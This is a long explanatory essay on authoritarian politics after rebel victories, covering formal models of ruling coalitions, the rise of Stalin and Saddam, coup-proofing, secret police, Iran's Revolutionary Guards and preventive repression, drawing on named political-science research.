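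The rebels who captured Ethiopia's capital in 1991 came mainly from Tigray, a northern region with a small share of the country's people. Before their victory, they sponsored an Oromo party to compete with the Oromo Liberation Front, which claimed to represent the largest ethnic group. The Front left the transitional government in 1992, and the victors' army defeated its fighters. The Tigrayans then governed Oromo areas through the sponsored party for a quarter of a century. In 2018, one of that party's leaders, Abiy Ahmed, became prime minister. He pushed the Tigrayans out of power in the central government, and by November 2020 the two sides were at war.

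*Rebel governance and violent politics when rebels win war*, Shelley Liu's post on The Journal of Politics blog, describes how such a party works locally. In Zimbabwe, the guerrillas of ZANU, now the ruling party ZANU-PF, had used civilians to gather supplies, collect information and organise rallies. After 1980 the same people and methods helped the party control elections. Liu combined colonial-era maps with seven rounds of opinion surveys and found that people in the wartime strongholds vote more and protest less, yet report less political freedom. The true difference in reported freedom may be larger, since frightened people tend to hide such complaints from interviewers. However, these areas may already have been unusual when the guerrillas chose them. Unlike the winners in Lyons's three cases, ZANU took office by winning an election after a peace agreement.

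### Syria since December 2024

The Islamist movement Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, captured Damascus on 8 December 2024. On 29 January 2025 the commanders of allied armed groups named him president. They also abolished the Baath party, the old army, the security agencies and parliament, suspended the constitution, and declared their own groups dissolved. This left many armed men without jobs or protection. In March, gunmen loyal to the old regime attacked the new security forces on the coast. The fighting, and the massacres of Alawite civilians by pro-government fighters, killed about 1,400 people. (The Alawites are the religious minority to which the Assad family belongs.)

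That month al-Sharaa signed an interim constitution written by a committee he had appointed. It provides for a five-year transition and lets him choose the judges of the constitutional court and a third of the 210 members of parliament. In October 2025 about 6,000 electors chose most of the other members. Local committees had selected the electors, under a national committee that al-Sharaa had also appointed. There was no vote in Suwayda, where most people are Druze, another religious minority, or in most of the Kurdish-led north-east. At the end of the year al-Sharaa had not named his 70 members, and parliament had not met.

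The armed groups have been harder to absorb. Several commanders whom Turkey had backed became heads of army divisions made up largely of their own men. The Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces agreed in March 2025 to join the state, but the two sides could not settle the terms. In January 2026 government troops took most of the group's territory, and on 30 January the group accepted a deal for its fighters to join the army in their own brigades. Druze militias still held much of Suwayda.

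Supporters of the government describe all this as emergency state-building. Millions of Syrians were living abroad or away from home, many without papers, and there was no reliable electoral roll. Critics see a victor putting himself in charge of every institution that could check him. The practical difficulties are a good reason for an indirect election, but they don't explain why the president should appoint a third of parliament and the whole constitutional court. The critics therefore have the better case on the constitution. Their case is less clear on the army, because men who keep their old units and commanders could still resist him.

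Al-Sharaa's methods may also affect the chance of another war. Political scientists who compared rebel victories from 1989 to 2015 found that civil war was more likely to return where the winner repressed armed challengers, changed the constitution unilaterally or only shared posts among the elite, and less likely where he negotiated constitutional reform with his challengers. Syria's interim constitution looks more like the unilateral kind, but the Kurdish-led forces negotiated their entry into the army, although under military pressure. The comparison can't prove that negotiation prevents war, since winners may be readier to negotiate with challengers who were unlikely to fight anyway. Renewed war also doesn't usually remove the winner from power. Only six of the 23 rebel governments in the comparison lost power, so a ruler who cares more about keeping office than about peace may still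 choose repression.

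## How a ruling group shrinks to one ruler

People who win a conflict together often turn on one another afterwards. In Svolik's count, insiders removed far more authoritarian leaders than popular revolts did. According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's data to 2012, reports that the share of autocrats ousted by revolts had tripled from only 4 per cent.

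Yet some rulers make themselves too powerful for their colleagues to remove. Stalin and Saddam Hussein both began as members of a group that could have removed them. Political scientists and economists have used simple mathematical models to explain how such a group can hold together and how it can shrink to a single ruler.

### When no promise binds

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model in 2008 of a group whose members cannot make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. The members share money, posts and influence in proportion to their power. Any members who together have more power than the rest can expel the rest and take their shares. Because no promise is binding, those who remain could then expel one another in the same way. A group is therefore stable only if it contains no smaller stable group that could expel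 the others and would gain by it.

In this model, two people can't rule together unless they are equally strong, because the stronger one expels the weaker. Three people can, for example if their strengths are 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third. If the two weaker people expelled the strongest, the weakest person's share of the pie would rise from a quarter to three-sevenths, but his partner would then expel him and he would have nothing. He therefore refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

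If three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest has more than half the total. He can expel the other two even if they unite, and he rules alone.

Adding a fourth member can lead the group to expel its strongest member. Suppose the members have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest has less than half of the total of 22, so he needs partners to expel anyone. But he is stronger than any two of the others combined, so he could later expel anyone who helped him. The three weaker members have a combined strength of 12, enough to expel him, and they know from the earlier example that they would be safe with one another. When they expel him, the weakest member's share rises from 14 per cent to 25 per cent.

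Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this case to the fall of Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, whom the other Soviet leaders arrested in June 1953, less than four months after Stalin's death. Gehlbach and colleagues show that adding a fifth man with a strength of 20, to represent Stalin, makes the whole group stable again. The other four could outvote him by 22 to 20, but Beria would not join them because they would remove him next. In the model, Beria was safe only while a stronger man was alive. Nobody has measured the strength of Politburo members, and these numbers were chosen after the event, so the example shows that such an outcome is logical but not that it happened for this reason.

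The model's most useful result is that a group can be stable without trust, a constitution or an arbiter. But the model keeps everyone's power fixed, so it can't explain how a man's strength rises from 5 to 8.

### Small steps and empty threats

In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the balance of power between a leader and his allies can change. The leader's position gives him chances to take power from them. He might put a friend in charge of the police, for example, or move a decision from a full committee to his own office. His allies see only ambiguous signs of this, because the friend may also be the best candidate. They could rebel, but they may fail and be killed.

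If the allies rebelled over every suspicious appointment, they would take the risk of rebelling for very little gain and would sometimes overthrow a leader who had kept his word. So they let small steps pass. Each step leaves the leader slightly stronger, which makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed. Each ally also has a reason to wait for someone else to take the risk.

The process can lead to two kinds of regime. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still credibly threaten to replace the leader, and his attempts to take more power may get him overthrown. In an established autocracy, he has succeeded in so many of these attempts that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him and have stopped trying, so power-sharing has become personal rule. Most leaders never get that far, because each attempt could provoke a rebellion that removes them.

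In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik give a formula that shows how fast the threat from a ruler's allies can fade as his own power grows. Suppose that governing a country takes 60 per cent of all the power in it. A ruler with 20 per cent must recruit allies who hold another 40. The people outside his coalition hold the remaining 40, so they need half of his allies to join them to govern without him. If his share grows to 30 per cent, he needs fewer allies, and two-thirds of them must defect to bring him down. At 35 per cent, four-fifths must defect, and at 40 per cent, all of them must. Above 40 per cent, he still needs allies, but they can't govern without him even if they all defect.

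In this version, each ally privately guesses what a challenger would give him and rebels if the guess exceeds ρ(r + b). Here ρ is the fraction of allies who must defect for the rebellion to succeed, r is the punishment for failing, and b is what the ruler currently pays. Because the formula adds punishment and pay together, a ruler can pay his allies less and deter them just as well by threatening harsher punishment.

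### Why dictators hold meetings

Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, and many of the others have had a ruling council. Boix and Svolik think these bodies help rulers and allies share power because they reduce secrecy. In a bad year there may be nothing to share, and secrecy keeps the allies from telling a bad year from a lie. To keep the ruler honest, they have to threaten rebellion whenever he claims to have nothing. If one year in five is bad and half of all rebellions succeed, even an honest ruler has a one in ten chance of being overthrown each year.

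Regular meetings where allies can see the accounts and discuss major decisions remove most of this danger. They also make cheating easier to spot, because a leader who wants to bypass the committee has to openly cancel its meetings or ignore its rules.

Meetings help only if the allies can still act on what they learn. Suppose a ruler values next year's gains at three-quarters of this year's, has one bad year in five, and owes his allies 40 per cent of the proceeds in a good one. In the model, if a rebellion would succeed half the time, he shares as agreed with or without meetings. If it would succeed 30 per cent of the time, he keeps his word only if there are meetings. At 20 per cent, he cheats either way. Meetings change his behaviour only within a fairly narrow range of odds in this example, so their larger benefit is probably preventing rebellions against honest rulers.

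Boix and Svolik use Mexico as an example of how institutions can stabilize a government. The country had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence, about one every nine months. After politicians founded a national ruling party in 1929, it settled into a peaceful handover to a new president every six years. Boix and Svolik also find, across many dictatorships, that leaders with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. But they also argue that institutions survive only where power is already fairly balanced, so some of the stability may come from that balance rather than from the institutions.

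Counting parties and legislatures also overstates how much power dictators share. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) distinguishes sharing power from sharing spoils. Saudi Arabia gives many citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no means of punishing the king if he stops providing them. A seat in a dictator's parliament may likewise give its holder little or no means of punishing the dictator.

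### The Soviet leadership, 1922 to 1938

In 1922 the Politburo, the Soviet party's top committee, had seven full members: Lenin, Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Stalin, Rykov and Tomsky. By the end of 1940 only Stalin was alive. Lenin died after a series of strokes, Tomsky killed himself when he faced arrest, Stalin had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Rykov shot, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico.

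Stalin became the party's general secretary in April 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. In January 1923 Lenin, already very ill, dictated a note urging his colleagues to remove Stalin from the job. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped him keep it because they were more afraid of Trotsky, who ran the army. Trotsky lost command of the army in January 1925. At the party congress that December, Zinoviev and Kamenev turned on Stalin, and Kamenev told the delegates that Stalin could not unite the party's leaders. They lost to Stalin, who had new allies in Rykov, Tomsky and Nikolai Bukharin, and whose office had helped to place many of the officials who controlled the delegations. By the end of 1930 all three of these allies had lost their seats in the Politburo.

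The coalition model fits this story badly. It predicts that nobody will join an expulsion that leaves him next to be expelled, yet Zinoviev and Kamenev did, and then Bukharin did too. They could have done this only if they misjudged how strong Stalin was or would become, and the model assumes that nobody makes such mistakes.

Svolik's model explains the mistake. Moving a provincial party secretary looked like routine administration, and no single transfer was worth fighting over. The 1921 ban on factions made fighting riskier, because anyone who organised against the general secretary was breaking party rules. The party's cohesion had protected it well from outsiders, but it also worked against Stalin's rivals. Trotsky, one of those rivals, told the 1924 party congress that nobody could be right against the party.

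Historians disagree about when Stalin's colleagues lost the power to remove him. Boix and Svolik date it to the purges of 1936 to 1938. The treatment of Martemyan Ryutin is some evidence for a late date. Ryutin, a party official, wrote a long attack on Stalin in 1932 that called for his removal, and was sentenced to ten years in prison. In January 1937 a court sentenced him to death, and the police shot him the same day. According to an old story, the Politburo refused Stalin's demand to execute Ryutin in 1932, but nobody has found documents that confirm it.

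Nikita Khrushchev later told the party that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934. The committee had the formal right to replace the leadership. Stalin had probably crossed Svolik's line before the worst of the purge, because a leader whose colleagues could still easily remove him would hardly have survived killing most of them. The purge then made his position unmistakable.

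The Politburo's written rules hardly changed, but after the purges Stalin made the main decisions with four to eight men he chose, often late at night and without minutes. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was in poor health and often away from Moscow, the rest of this group held about forty formal meetings a year without him, with agendas and a committee structure. Boix and Svolik infer that his excessive power, rather than any flaw in the rules, had stopped the Politburo from working. The inference is reasonable, although the others might have needed to meet simply because he was ill. After Stalin's death the Politburo became a real committee again. In 1957 most of its members tried to remove Khrushchev, partly because they feared he was preparing to remove them.

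### Baghdad, July 1979

Iraq's Baath party is a good example of a ruling group narrowing, though it took power through a coup, in July 1968, rather than by winning a war. The party had needed the help of two officers from outside the party, and it forced them out thirteen days after the coup. Over the next decade Saddam Hussein, deputy to President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, built up the party's security services, while several senior officers who might have rivalled him lost their posts.

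On 16 July 1979 Bakr resigned, officially because of his health, and Saddam replaced him. Muhyi Abdul-Hussein Mashhadi, secretary of the regime's highest body, the Revolutionary Command Council, had reportedly asked for a vote on the change. On 22 July Saddam gathered several hundred party officials in a hall in Baghdad and had the meeting filmed. Mashhadi, by then a prisoner, confessed to a plot with Syria. Guards led more than sixty officials from the hall as their names were read out, while others shouted their loyalty to Saddam. A party court sentenced 22 people to death, including five members of the council. Saddam made senior party members take part in the firing squads.

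Few historians believe the plot was real. In the coalition model, Saddam looks like the man with a strength of 8, whom the others could not have stopped even together. Svolik's model describes how he gained that strength, through ten years of appointments inside agencies that were secret even from most of the leadership. The coalition model also implies that such a man should expel everyone else, but Saddam kept most of the council because he needed people to run the ministries, the party and the army. The firing squads made those who stayed share the guilt, and the film showed everyone else how a failed rebellion would be punished.

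The timing may have had more to do with Syria. Iraq and Syria had been negotiating a union since late 1978 that might have given Syria's president a senior place in a joint leadership and lowered Saddam's rank. Neither model includes foreign states. Despite two disastrous wars, no insider removed Saddam, and he ruled until the American-led invasion of 2003.

### China after Mao

China's leader, Mao Zedong, died in September 1976. Within a month his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had joined with senior military and security figures to arrest the "Gang of Four", the radicals around Mao's widow. Deng Xiaoping and his allies had pushed Hua aside by 1981, but they did not kill or imprison him, and he kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002.

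Deng was the most powerful man in the country, though he never held the top party post. He needed the agreement of other veterans of the revolution, who had followers of their own in the party and the army. In 1982 a new constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. Jiang Zemin passed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu passed it to Xi Jinping in 2012. No leader in those years had nearly as much power over his colleagues as Mao had.

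This was power-sharing among a small elite, and it did not always follow the rules. The veterans forced out two party leaders, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, and Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I* summarises research that gives such an old guard the central role in restraining a new leader. Retired or senior figures with long experience and loyal subordinates can do this if they trust one another enough to act together.

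By the time Xi took over, most of the veterans were dead. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader, a post that had never had a formal limit. As Boix and Svolik's model predicts, the written limit was abolished after most of the people who could enforce it had died. It is harder to say whether Xi's rule is now an established autocracy in Svolik's sense. His colleagues may be unable to remove him or may not want to, and outsiders can't tell which unless someone tries.

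### Does personal rule shorten a regime's life?

Svolik counted leaders, whereas Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a dataset of regimes, covering every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. In their later book, *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), they argue that personal rule is more likely when the group that seized power was already divided, because the leader can bargain with each faction separately and use one against another. A party or officer corps that became disciplined before taking power is better able to resist him collectively.

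The victors of long wars and revolutions usually have such organisations, which lowers the risk of one-man rule but doesn't remove it. The Bolsheviks had been an organised party for well over a decade before 1917, and Mao's party had fought for more than twenty years before it won, yet one man came to dominate each.

Personal regimes seem to last longer than military ones but not as long as single-party ones. In a 1999 count, Geddes found that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, personal ones about fifteen and single-party ones about twenty-three. The 2018 book adds that personal regimes are less likely to survive the loss of their leader. Personal rule may not cause all of this difference, because one man can more easily take over a regime that is already fragile.

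The Soviet Union and China are exceptions, since each regime outlived its personal ruler by decades. Stalin and Mao terrorised their parties but did not abolish them, so their successors could use the party to share power again. Franco's successors had much less of an organisation to use. Making himself irreplaceable may therefore help a winner stay in power until he dies, but it may also make his regime less likely to survive him.

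### What the models leave out

Both models describe a handful of people who want power or its rewards. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, warn that this kind of analysis can exaggerate the importance of individuals, and their survey sets aside emotion, religion, culture and psychology. These are large omissions for revolutionary movements. Several of the old Bolsheviks who confessed to imaginary crimes in the 1930s had been tortured or threatened, but some also seem to have thought they owed the party a last service.

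A ruling group does not usually shrink to one ruler. Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that many dictatorships are in a lasting balance between factions, none of which can defeat the others. The coalition model allows for this. It is easy to forget how common ruling committees without a dominant member are, because Stalin and Saddam are much better known.

The models also treat power as something a person owns, when in practice it depends on whether others obey him at the critical moment. In June 1953 Beria commanded the police and had troops of his own, which on paper made him the most dangerous man in Moscow. His colleagues had a group of army officers wait in a room next to their meeting. When the officers came in and arrested him, his own forces did nothing.

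## Keeping the army and the secret police loyal

Beria's forces betrayed him by doing nothing. Most accounts of the guardianship dilemma focus on coups and overlook this kind of disloyalty. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that soldiers can also betray a ruler by standing aside while a popular revolt or rebellion removes him.

A competent army has good reason to stand aside during a revolt, because the next government will probably want to keep it. Egypt's generals let President Hosni Mubarak fall in February 2011 and kept their budget and their companies. A ruler can therefore be safer with a weak army that always fights because no other government would employ its officers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a competent army defeats 90 per cent of the revolts it fights, but fights only half the time. It saves the ruler in 45 per cent of revolts. A weak army that fights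 every revolt and defeats half of them saves him in 50 per cent.

Paine concludes that rulers put competence first only when they face a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite. Officers will then fight because they too would lose everything. The winner of a revolution may benefit from this in his early years, because his officers can expect prison or worse if the old order returns. They have less reason to fight once the likely alternative is a moderate government that would let them keep their ranks and pensions.

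### Coup-proofing and what it costs

The best-known form of coup-proofing is to build rival forces, such as a presidential guard or a militia, outside the army's chain of command. These forces compete with the army for recruits and equipment and may never have trained to fight beside it. By 2003, Saddam Hussein had a regular army, a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard and a militia. He trusted only the Special Republican Guard inside Baghdad, which made the city harder to defend against the American invasion.

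Rulers also create intelligence agencies with overlapping duties, so that each can report on the others. Syria under the Assads had four main ones. But such agencies duplicate work and keep information to themselves.

Recruiting from a trusted group can produce very loyal officers. The Assads gave key commands to fellow Alawites, many of whom expected to suffer if the regime fell, and most of these officers kept fighting for it after the 2011 uprising. But recruiting this way passes over better candidates and gives soldiers outside the group little reason to risk their lives. In late 2024 the Syrian army, full of badly paid conscripts, collapsed in less than two weeks.

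Political officers watch commanders from inside their own units. In the Red Army, they at times had to countersign the commander's orders, which slowed decisions and let the two blame each other for failures. Stalin restored this system in July 1941, when he feared his armies would disintegrate, and abolished it in October 1942, when he needed them to fight better.

Rotating officers between posts keeps them from building a personal following. In December 1973, Mao made eight of China's regional commanders exchange posts. Some had commanded the same region for more than a decade. But a newly arrived commander does not know his troops or the terrain.

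A ruler can reverse some of these measures if the danger from abroad becomes great enough. Caitlin Talmadge shows this in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), using the example of Iraq's war with Iran. Saddam had promoted officers for loyalty, restricted their training and made them refer decisions to Baghdad. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let selected units train realistically and gave their commanders more freedom. Those units retook Faw in April 1988 in about two days. The army was much the same as before, so its earlier failures seem to have come largely from the restrictions.

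### Do rival forces prevent coups?

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that rival forces make coups more likely to fail, using data on security forces in many countries and close studies of sixteen coup attempts. One possible explanation is that plotters can't coordinate, because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would arouse suspicion if they did. De Bruin found more support for another explanation, that some soldiers have a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for instance, can expect successful plotters to disband it. The same reasoning stops people from joining an expulsion in the coalition model.

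De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) also finds that rival forces do not deter officers from attempting coups. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains that creating a new force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. The army may see the new force as a sign that it will soon lose money and status, and officers who want to act have a reason to do so before the force is ready.

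The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also compares four rulers who created new forces in the 1960s and 1970s. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone built paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keïta in Mali built a popular militia and lost power in a coup in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah's fall in Ghana fits the statistics less well, because he had built a presidential guard, one of the seemingly safer types of force.

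A ruler who suspects a plot is more likely to create a new force, and also more likely to face a coup attempt whether or not he creates one. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule out this explanation for the rise in attempts. The lower success rate is harder to attribute to other causes, because she found only weak links between an army's strength and either the outcome of coups or the use of rival forces.

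A ruler may still gain on balance from having an armed force that rivals the military. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, and if a rival force halved that rate, attempts would have to more than double before more coups succeeded. But this calculation leaves out the risk of civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, though they are more likely to where the military has an armed rival. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with an attempt there in 1965 that became a civil war.

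The danger may also depend on when the ruler builds the force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's ability to build one. A failed coup might help him because it exposes disloyal officers and gives him an excuse to arrest them.

### Divided services and violence against the public

Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that coup-proofing makes repression more violent. A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides his security services and recruits them from a narrow group. These services know less about the population, so they punish more people at random. They also compete to look zealous, and their members have few ties to the victims. A ruler who mainly fears the public does better with unified services drawn from the whole population, because they share information and can understand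 the people they watch.

Greitens develops the argument with three anti-communist dictatorships in Asia. In Taiwan, Chinese Nationalist troops killed thousands of people after an uprising in 1947. The security agencies there were fragmented, and many of their staff came from the mainland and knew little about the island. After losing the mainland in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek feared communist infiltration and had his son, Chiang Ching-kuo, coordinate the agencies more closely. Executions remained common in the early 1950s but declined as the agencies came to know the population better.

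In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos relied increasingly on Fabian Ver, a relative who controlled both the presidential guard and the main intelligence agency, and he favoured officers from his home region. Killings by the security forces rose in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A communist insurgency was also growing, so the organisation of the services may not be the only cause. In 1986 the defence minister and a senior general whom Ver had sidelined led a revolt, and Marcos fled.

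In South Korea, Park Chung-hee set the intelligence agency, his presidential guard and the army's security command against one another, which let one official kill him and another take over. In October 1979 the head of the intelligence agency, who had quarrelled with the chief of the guard over how to handle protests, shot both him and Park at dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, the head of the army's security command, ran the investigation and used it to take control of the army. His troops killed at least 200 people in Gwangju the following May.

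These comparisons support Greitens's argument because the level of violence changed within each country as the services changed. But unified services don't guarantee restraint. In 1937 and 1938 a single Soviet police organisation, the NKVD, shot about 680,000 people, many of them to meet quotas from Moscow. A ruler with better information can choose his victims more carefully, but he may not want to.

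### Why rebel armies overthrow fewer rulers

Rebels who win power seem to escape much of the guardianship dilemma. Meng and Paine's African data include 21 regimes founded by rebels who had either fought a colonial power or won a civil war after independence. In any given year, these regimes were about four to five percentage points less likely to break down than other African autocracies, and their odds of breakdown were roughly a quarter as high. Together these estimates suggest a yearly risk of about 1.5 per cent for rebel regimes and 6 per cent for the rest. At those rates, about three-quarters of rebel regimes would last twenty years, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

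The results for coups are similar. The odds of a successful coup in a given year were about a quarter to a third of those in other autocracies, depending on what else the model controlled for. The estimate for winners of civil wars was even lower, but much less precise because such regimes had so few coups.

With only 21 regimes, one or two unusual countries could distort the result. Meng and Paine removed each country in turn, and the difference in regime breakdown remained. They also dropped the six rebel regimes that Lachapelle and colleagues count as revolutionary, and the remaining rebel regimes had at least as large an advantage. This matters for Levitsky and Way's theory because it means rebels can build durable regimes without trying to remake society.

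Another worry is that some countries were likely to have both a rebellion and a stable regime afterwards. Meng and Paine address this by using land suited to European farming to stand in for the chance of a liberation war, since politics did not determine the climate. Europeans settled most heavily where they could farm as they did at home, and settlers resisted majority rule. All seven of the African territories with the largest shares of Europeans had a major war of liberation, compared with only one of the 25 with the smallest. With this method, Meng and Paine also find that liberation regimes were less likely to break down.

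The method works only if suitable land had no other substantial effect on how long regimes lasted. Meng and Paine calculate that the result would lose statistical significance if about 30 per cent of the land's effect came through some other route. They consider that a large violation of the assumption, but it seems possible, since settlers also left behind roads, railways and larger bureaucracies. The result for civil war winners doesn't rely on this method.

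Meng and Paine credit this durability to power-sharing, and part of their evidence is that rebel regimes more often had a defence minister other than the ruler. A ruler who keeps the post gives no colleague formal authority over the whole army. Mobutu Sese Seko, who came to power in a coup, was his own defence minister for much of his rule in Zaire. Mozambique's rebels gave the job to Alberto Chipande, the guerrilla who, by their official account, fired the first shot of the war against Portugal. The appointment is a sensible but indirect measure of power-sharing, because some ministers are figureheads. A ruler who is already safe from coups also risks less by appointing a minister, so the appointment may be a result of stability rather than its cause.

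Some rebel commanders disobey the new ruler after victory. Martin (2021), in *Insurgent Armies*, uses a worldwide dataset of movements that have won since the Second World War to argue that whether they do depends on how dangerous the war was. Commanders who faced intense threats have less reason to challenge the ruler afterwards and are less able to raise supporters outside the official army.

Martin's two case studies are Zimbabwe and Côte d'Ivoire. Zimbabwe's guerrillas fought a strong Rhodesian army that raided their bases abroad. In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels held the north from 2002 behind a line that French and United Nations troops patrolled. With little fighting to do, their zone commanders taxed trade and built private followings. They helped Alassane Ouattara take power in 2011 and joined his army, but former rebels mutinied over pay in 2017 and the government gave in. The peacekeepers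 saved lives by keeping the two sides apart, but they probably also gave the commanders time to become independent.

Martin agrees with Meng and Paine that hard wars make armies loyal, but explains it differently. Meng and Paine argue that commanders come out of the war powerful and stay loyal because the ruler shares office with them, while Martin argues that they stay loyal because they have little power of their own outside the army. Both could be true of the same commander, who may lead thousands of men but have no way to feed them without the movement. This loyalty can end, as it did in Zimbabwe, where the army kept Robert Mugabe in power for 37 years, then removed him in November 2017 after he dismissed the vice-president whom the generals wanted as his successor.

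Governments that win civil wars often have to deal with allied militias too. *Security Consolidation in the Aftermath of Civil War* (2021) tracks such militias after conflicts between 1989 and 2014. Governments were more likely to break up a militia if there was a salient ethnic difference between it and the ruling elite. They were most likely to absorb one when the army was strong enough and easy to reorganise. Weak governments, which have the most to fear from militias, may therefore be the least able to absorb them.

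### Iran's Revolutionary Guards

Iran's revolution succeeded in February 1979 when the shah's generals declared the army neutral. The new leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, still had no reason to trust them. His government executed dozens of senior officers and dismissed thousands of others. It kept the regular army, but in May Khomeini formally established the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps alongside it.

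In July 1980 the authorities uncovered a coup plot centred on an air base near Hamadan. This fits De Bruin's finding that new rival forces provoke coup attempts, though the purges and executions had given officers other reasons to rebel. Two months later Iraq invaded. The Guards grew from a few thousand men to several hundred thousand, recruiting heavily among volunteers who believed in the revolution. The Guards were brave but poorly trained, and they quarrelled with the regular army over tactics. Enormous numbers of people died in their mass infantry attacks.

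After the war ended in 1988, the government gave the Guards construction contracts, and their companies later spread into oil, telecommunications and other industries. The Guards also became bolder in politics. In July 1999, during student protests, 24 of their commanders warned the reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, that their patience was running out. The Guards and the Basij, the militia they control, helped crush the protests after the disputed election of 2009 and those of 2022.

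The Guards are themselves subject to several forms of coup-proofing. The supreme leader appoints their commander and has clerical representatives at different levels of the organisation. Their intelligence branch overlaps with the civilian intelligence ministry. But the top post has rotated slowly, and two successive commanders each served ten years or more.

Israel killed the commander of the Guards and several other senior officers on the first day of its attack in June 2025. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, named a new commander almost at once, and no unit rebelled during the twelve days of war. Israel knew where to find these men, which suggests that the rival agencies had been better at watching Iranians than at catching foreign spies.

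At the end of 2025 Iran's Revolutionary Guards were the regime's most powerful armed organisation and one of the country's largest economic interests. They have worked as a safeguard against the army, in that no coup has succeeded in Iran since 1979. But the regular army now has too little political influence to check the Guards. The Guards' wealth gives them a strong reason to defend the regime, and it still leaves them free to decide who should lead it.

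### When soldiers refuse

All these methods leave a ruler dependent on people who can refuse an order, though AI forces might change that. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of police, soldiers and party militiamen. Some militiamen had refused to turn up, but the leaders' hesitation explains more about that night than disobedience does. They never sent a clear order to shoot. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz in East Berlin for instructions, received no immediate answer and let the march go ahead. Police had beaten demonstrators in Berlin and Dresden days before, so they were willing to use some force. Mikhail Gorbachev was also unwilling to use Soviet troops to save the regime.

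Disobedience helped defeat the August 1991 coup in Moscow, when senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit would not attack, and several generals stalled or changed sides. The officers had reason to fear that politicians would blame them for the violence. Alpha had helped seize the television tower in Vilnius that January, when more than a dozen civilians died, and Gorbachev had denied giving the order. The officers' own accounts need some caution, because once the coup had failed they had a reason to say they had refused.

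Whether soldiers obey depends heavily on who gives the order. In October 1993 President Yeltsin told the army to attack the same parliament building because his opponents in parliament were inside. The defence minister wanted the order in writing, but he obeyed once he had it, and tanks shelled the building.

News reports in January 2011 credited Tunisia's army chief, Rachid Ammar, with refusing an order to shoot protesters. Later accounts cast doubt on whether anyone gave him such an order. The police had done most of the shooting, and on 14 January one of their commanders, Samir Tarhouni, detained relatives of President Ben Ali's wife at Tunis airport. Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia that evening. He had kept the army small and poor, which reduced the danger of a coup but gave its officers little reason to save him.

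The refusals in Leipzig and Moscow are famous because the regimes fell, which makes refusals look more decisive than they usually are. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the best units in the Chinese army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His unit went into the city under other officers and took part in the killing. Deng Xiaoping had made clear that he would use force, so officers who were considering a refusal could expect no one to join them. Officers in Leipzig and Moscow, by contrast, had good reason to think that the men giving the orders would soon lose power.

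## Suppressing dissent and controlling the population

Deng needed officers who would attack Beijing because protesters had already filled the centre of the city. Most authoritarian rulers try to stop their opponents long before that. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, argue that such rulers keep power mainly through preventive repression, the routine work security agencies do to stop opponents from organising. Police who arrest a union organiser before a strike are preventing dissent, while a court that jails the strikers afterwards is punishing it, though the jailing may also deter future strikes.

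Preventive repression is hard to study because, when it succeeds, there is little dissent to count. If police arrest the organisers before a march, no march appears in the records. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) addresses this problem with rainfall data from African provinces and American states, since rain keeps people off the streets whatever the government is planning. Where governments practised preventive repression, the amount of dissent had no significant effect on how much they repressed in response. A country with few clashes between police and protesters may therefore be either free or very repressive.

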